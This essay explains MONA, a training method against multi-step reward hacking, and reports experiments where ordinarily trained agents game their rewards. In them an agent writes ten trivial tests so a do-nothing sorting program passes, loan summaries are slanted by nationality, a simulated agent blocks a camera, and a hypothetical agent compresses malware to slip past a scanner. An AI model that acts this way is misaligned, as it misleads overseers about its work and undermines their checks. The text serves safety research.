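An experienced mechanic can tell that a neglected machine will break down before it does. Training can use forecasts like this instead of waiting for late results. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a method that does this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It sets the optimization horizon to one step, so training ignores all later rewards, and adds to each action's reward an overseer's judgement of how useful that action will be in the long run.

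The idea goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Such an agent takes the action it expects its overseer would rate most highly after careful thought, rather than the one it expects to achieve a goal. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a precise training method and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Two sources of foresight

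Training can make an agent take account of the future in two ways. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so the agent learns whatever leads to high reward later, even if nobody understands why it works. The alternative is to include a forecast in the reward itself, so that an action gets credit only for benefits the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the second kind of foresight is much easier to understand and control, and MONA relies on it entirely. At each step, training maximizes

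immediate reward + approval

The immediate reward is the task reward for that step. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects.

In the earlier machine example, skipping maintenance gains 3 now and loses 5 later, while tampering with the meter loses 3 now and adds 5 to later readings. No discount factor produced an agent that maintained the machine without tampering. Now suppose an overseer foresees the damage from skipping maintenance and gives it an approval of −5, but sees no benefit in tampering with the meter and gives that 0. The agent takes an action if its immediate payoff plus the overseer's approval is above zero.

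| Action | Next reward only | All later rewards too | Next reward plus approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping maintenance | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| Tampering with the meter | −3 | +2 | −3 |

Only the agent in the last column maintains the machine and leaves the meter alone. The overseer only has to see no reason to reward the tampering, even if it doesn't recognize the tampering as cheating.

Such an agent's performance depends on the overseer's forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for an action equals the total reward an expert could go on to earn after it, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The agent can always choose the action the expert would have chosen, so it chooses a different one only if that is at least as good. An agent that imitates the expert can't improve on the expert in this way.

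### Why later rewards stop mattering

An agent has an incentive to influence something only if doing so can raise a reward that training counts. Farquhar and colleagues use this principle and a causal diagram to prove that a MONA agent gains nothing by arranging later rewards, for example by blocking a camera. In ordinary training, each action can affect a counted reward through every later state. MONA removes all of these causal paths. The agent can still gain by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is, but not by setting up high approval at a later step.

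In practice, the researchers cut each recorded run into one-step episodes, add the overseer's approval and train as usual. The rest of the development process has to be equally short-sighted. If a developer trained 20 MONA agents and kept the one with the best final results, later rewards would again influence which agent is selected, as they did through the outer selection loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

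### Tests that are easy to pass

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests that were then used to score its own programs. Each episode had two steps. First, the agent read a short programming problem and wrote ten tests, each consisting of an input and the expected output. Another copy of the model scored these tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions didn't mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The agent then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program.

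Suppose the agent can write either thorough tests or trivial ones. Apart from the weight of one tenth, the numbers are invented.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| Reward for the program | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | **0.79** | **1.08** |

Ordinary training rewards the agent for writing tests according to the total, which reinforces writing trivial tests, while MONA uses only the first row, which reinforces writing thorough ones. At the second step, both methods train the agent to pass whatever tests it has written. If the tests are thorough, the agent usually has to solve the problem to pass them.

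The real agents behaved in much the same way. Ordinary training produced higher measured reward than MONA, but the resulting programs did worse on a set of good tests that the agents never saw. One task was to sort a list of numbers. After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

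Both agents received the same rewards for the same actions, and both tried trivial tests during training. They differed because training credited the tests with the program's later success for only one agent.

The experiment doesn't show that MONA would work with a grader that rewarded only correctness, because the team never tested one. In June 2025 David Lindner, one of the researchers, told the podcast host Filan, in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, that the experiment's grader probably also rewarded more comprehensive tests. If trivial and thorough tests had scored the same, MONA would have given the agent no reason to prefer either, and the result would have depended on which kind it already tended to write. Lindner defends the imperfect grader as a realistic stand-in for a person who would find ten identical tests odd without knowing exactly what was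 wrong.

### Longer horizons and noisier approval

In a second experiment, the agent summarized loan applications and then accepted or rejected them using only its summaries. It lost reward if a summary mentioned the applicant's nationality. Under ordinary training, its decisions still came to depend on nationality, but under MONA they did not.

The camera task is a simulation on a small grid, simple enough that Farquhar and colleagues could vary the optimization horizon. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can then push both into the hole.

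To simulate an overseer, the researchers calculated the reward that an agent doing the task properly could still expect from each position. They used this figure as the overseer's approval, sometimes adding random errors. An agent with an optimization horizon of several steps added up the rewards over those steps and the approval for the position it reached at the end.

With accurate approval, one-step agents did what the designers intended, and agents blocked the camera more as their horizons grew longer. As the approval became noisier, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. Even with very noisy approval, the researchers could find a horizon long enough for good performance but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera. With no approval, agents needed a longer horizon to learn the task, although they blocked the camera less than agents with very noisy approval.

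In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without the agent learning to block it. But a developer wouldn't know how many steps an undiscovered exploit takes, and would have to guess cautiously.

In another experiment, MONA training started with an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and the agent stopped doing so. This suggests that the method changes what training reinforces, and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering the exploit.

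The researchers designed all three tasks so that multi-step reward hacking would appear. In another task, two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions and could have earned more by taking turns to win cheaply. Ordinary training never made them cooperate reliably, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented that cooperation. Multi-step exploits therefore don't always emerge even when they would increase reward, at least with the training methods and models of that time.

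### When approval depends on outcomes

An obvious way to improve the overseer's forecasts is to simulate what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. A copy of the model, kept fixed during training, read each summary and decided whether to grant the loan. The reward for that decision was then used as the approval for the summary.

Multi-step reward hacking returned, even though the optimization horizon was still one step. The agent learned to describe applicants more or less favourably depending on their nationality, and the frozen copy decided accordingly. Freezing the copy prevented the agent from developing a code with its future self, but the agent could still learn how the copy reacted to an unfavourable summary.

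The same thing would happen with the machine. An overseer who simulated the next five meter readings before judging the tampering would see them rise by 5. If the overseer based approval on those readings, tampering would score 5 − 3 = 2, and the agent would learn to tamper.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, which the table lists from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
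|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help if the overseer finished the task | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts whether it would help if the agent continued | Excludes plans whose benefits the overseer can't see |
| Asks better forecasters, such as a prediction market | They may foresee a high reward without reporting that it comes from an exploit |
| Finishes the task in a simulation and looks at the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing an exploit |
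| Has the agent finish the task in a simulation | Allows any exploit that works in the simulation |
| Waits for the real result | Has the same incentives as ordinary training |

The fourth method failed in the loan experiment, with the frozen copy as the overseer. Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation works similarly, but people who shopped with a chat model trained with it made much better decisions than people whose model was trained on immediate ratings.

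The two results are compatible because the tasks measured different outcomes. The shopping simulation checked whether a product met the customer's requirements, which is what the customer cared about. The loan task rewarded the agent for matching decisions that favoured one nationality, a bias the designers didn't want it to learn. Simulating the consequences more accurately would only have helped the agent match those decisions.

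Hindsight is therefore valuable when the final measurement is sound and people can't predict its result. Few overseers could say in advance whether a tenant's legal argument will persuade a landlord, and a confident overseer with poor legal knowledge would train the model to give bad advice. MONA has no way to correct such an overseer. But if an agent can affect the measurement without anyone noticing, training on the final result rewards the agent for doing so.

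Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can reduce flattery, which takes only one step, but expect it to encourage multi-step exploits in more capable systems. They would rather keep judging actions in advance and reduce flattery by other means, such as giving overseers better tools. Their experiment supports the concern about exploits but doesn't show that those other means would be good enough.

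An overseer can also approve a step that leads to a bad outcome because they foresee its result without understanding how it will come about. Filan gives the example of an AI system that sets up a complicated corporate structure. The overseer correctly predicts that it will be profitable, but doesn't realize that the profits will come from something disreputable, and so approves. The overseer would not have approved if they had foreseen no profits or had understood the whole scheme. Lindner considers it unlikely that a person who thinks a plan through would predict its result without understanding how it comes about, but agrees that a prediction market could produce such a prediction.

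The overseer can still take some outcomes into account. Farquhar and colleagues recommend showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. If an agent booking a restaurant table clicks on "Menu", the overseer sees that the wrong page has opened and can approve of going back. This corrects simple mistakes without rewarding an exploit that takes many steps to work, because the exploit would not yet have produced anything to reward.

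### A learned overseer

People can't judge every action in a long training run, so a developer would probably train a model to predict their approval. Heath (2026) tested a simple version of this in the camera task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

Heath first checked the original result using data the DeepMind team had released. Agents with ordinary training exploited the camera in 91.5 percent of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7 percent. MONA agents with accurate approval never exploited the camera and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent. Heath did not retrain the agents, so these figures confirm the published contrast but aren't an independent replication.

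For the learned overseer, Heath trained one model to predict how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour, and another to predict the same for reward hacking. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. The best agent trained this way never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 percent of cases.

That is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat. It also isn't strong evidence against learned approval, because the agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most versions only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent, or one that blocked the camera.

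The second model also makes the test easier than the problem MONA is meant to solve. A developer needs examples of reward hacking to train that model, and wouldn't have any for an exploit nobody had recognized.

None of these experiments tested a capable agent on a long, realistic task. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the camera task, which allowed 50, took place on a tiny grid. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations, but that reinforcement learning with language-model agents had been too difficult when the project began. By mid-2025 he expected such tests to be much easier.

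### What MONA costs and what it leaves unsolved

MONA does not discourage exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The penalty for long programs discouraged this.

Flattery is a more important case. Lindner points out that training chat models on ratings of single replies is already close to MONA, so MONA would not remove the flattery that this training produces.

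Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step faults are easier to detect, because one action gives an agent fewer ways to mislead the overseer or interfere with the measurement. This is plausible for a program full of copied answers but less convincing for flattery, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described flattering models as objective.

A MONA agent also can't learn good plans that its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would have had great difficulty producing it. But Filan thinks a top player of the time might have rated the move highly, because commentators took it seriously once they saw it. Lindner suggests a team of experts could also debate such a move before judging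 it. Filan proposes training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass the amateur.

An agent trained this way could probably surpass the overseer to some extent, because recognizing a good idea is often easier than having one. Lindner says he often approves of research proposals he would never have thought of himself. But careful judgement takes a lot of resources, and Lindner expects approval to use more than simpler training might save.

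Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when developers could still find and fix most reward hacking, but they expect this to become harder. Suppose an agent trained to make money begins sending malicious software by email, and a scanner catches it. If ordinary training penalizes the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the software unless doing so looks useful to the overseer.

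Developers also have to decide how much work counts as one step. An agent might work for an hour before the overseer assesses its approach, instead of working for a day and getting a reward for the result. Longer steps give the agent more freedom to find good solutions, but also more room for exploits within a step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that people can evaluate accurately, as long as the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. For a very capable agent, that step might be very short.

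Even with a suitable step, MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee good behaviour. Each step towards an exploit might happen to look like the best one available. An agent could also have long-term goals from other training, which MONA does not remove. The agent might use a single action to commit itself to a plan that serves such a goal, even though this would earn it no extra reward.

### The overseer as an investor

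A MONA overseer resembles an investor who values a company's plan before it has produced any profit. The overseer's approval, like a share price, reflects expected future results, so it can reward even an agent with a one-step horizon for actions whose benefits come later.

Unlike the investors in Stein's model, an overseer can see what each agent does and give lower approval only to those that skip maintenance. That helps only if the overseer understands the action. The slanted loan summaries were visible, but a reader would have had to compare many of them to notice the pattern.

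Investors and overseers should also reward different things. Investors pay for the profits they expect, regardless of how the company makes them. Bazaarvoice's share price rose after it bought its closest competitor, although the purchase threatened competition. A MONA overseer is supposed to withhold approval from such a plan. A share price works more like the prediction market that Farquhar and colleagues warn against, because it can reward an exploit that traders foresee but the overseer doesn't.

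Investors who overvalue bad plans eventually lose money, which gives them a reason to improve their forecasts. MONA has no such correction, because the approval for an action doesn't change when its results arrive. Overseers could study past results to become better forecasters, but Farquhar and colleagues rule out approval that developers derive from outcomes. An overseer who learned from past rewards would start to approve of any kind of action that had earned high rewards through an unnoticed exploit.
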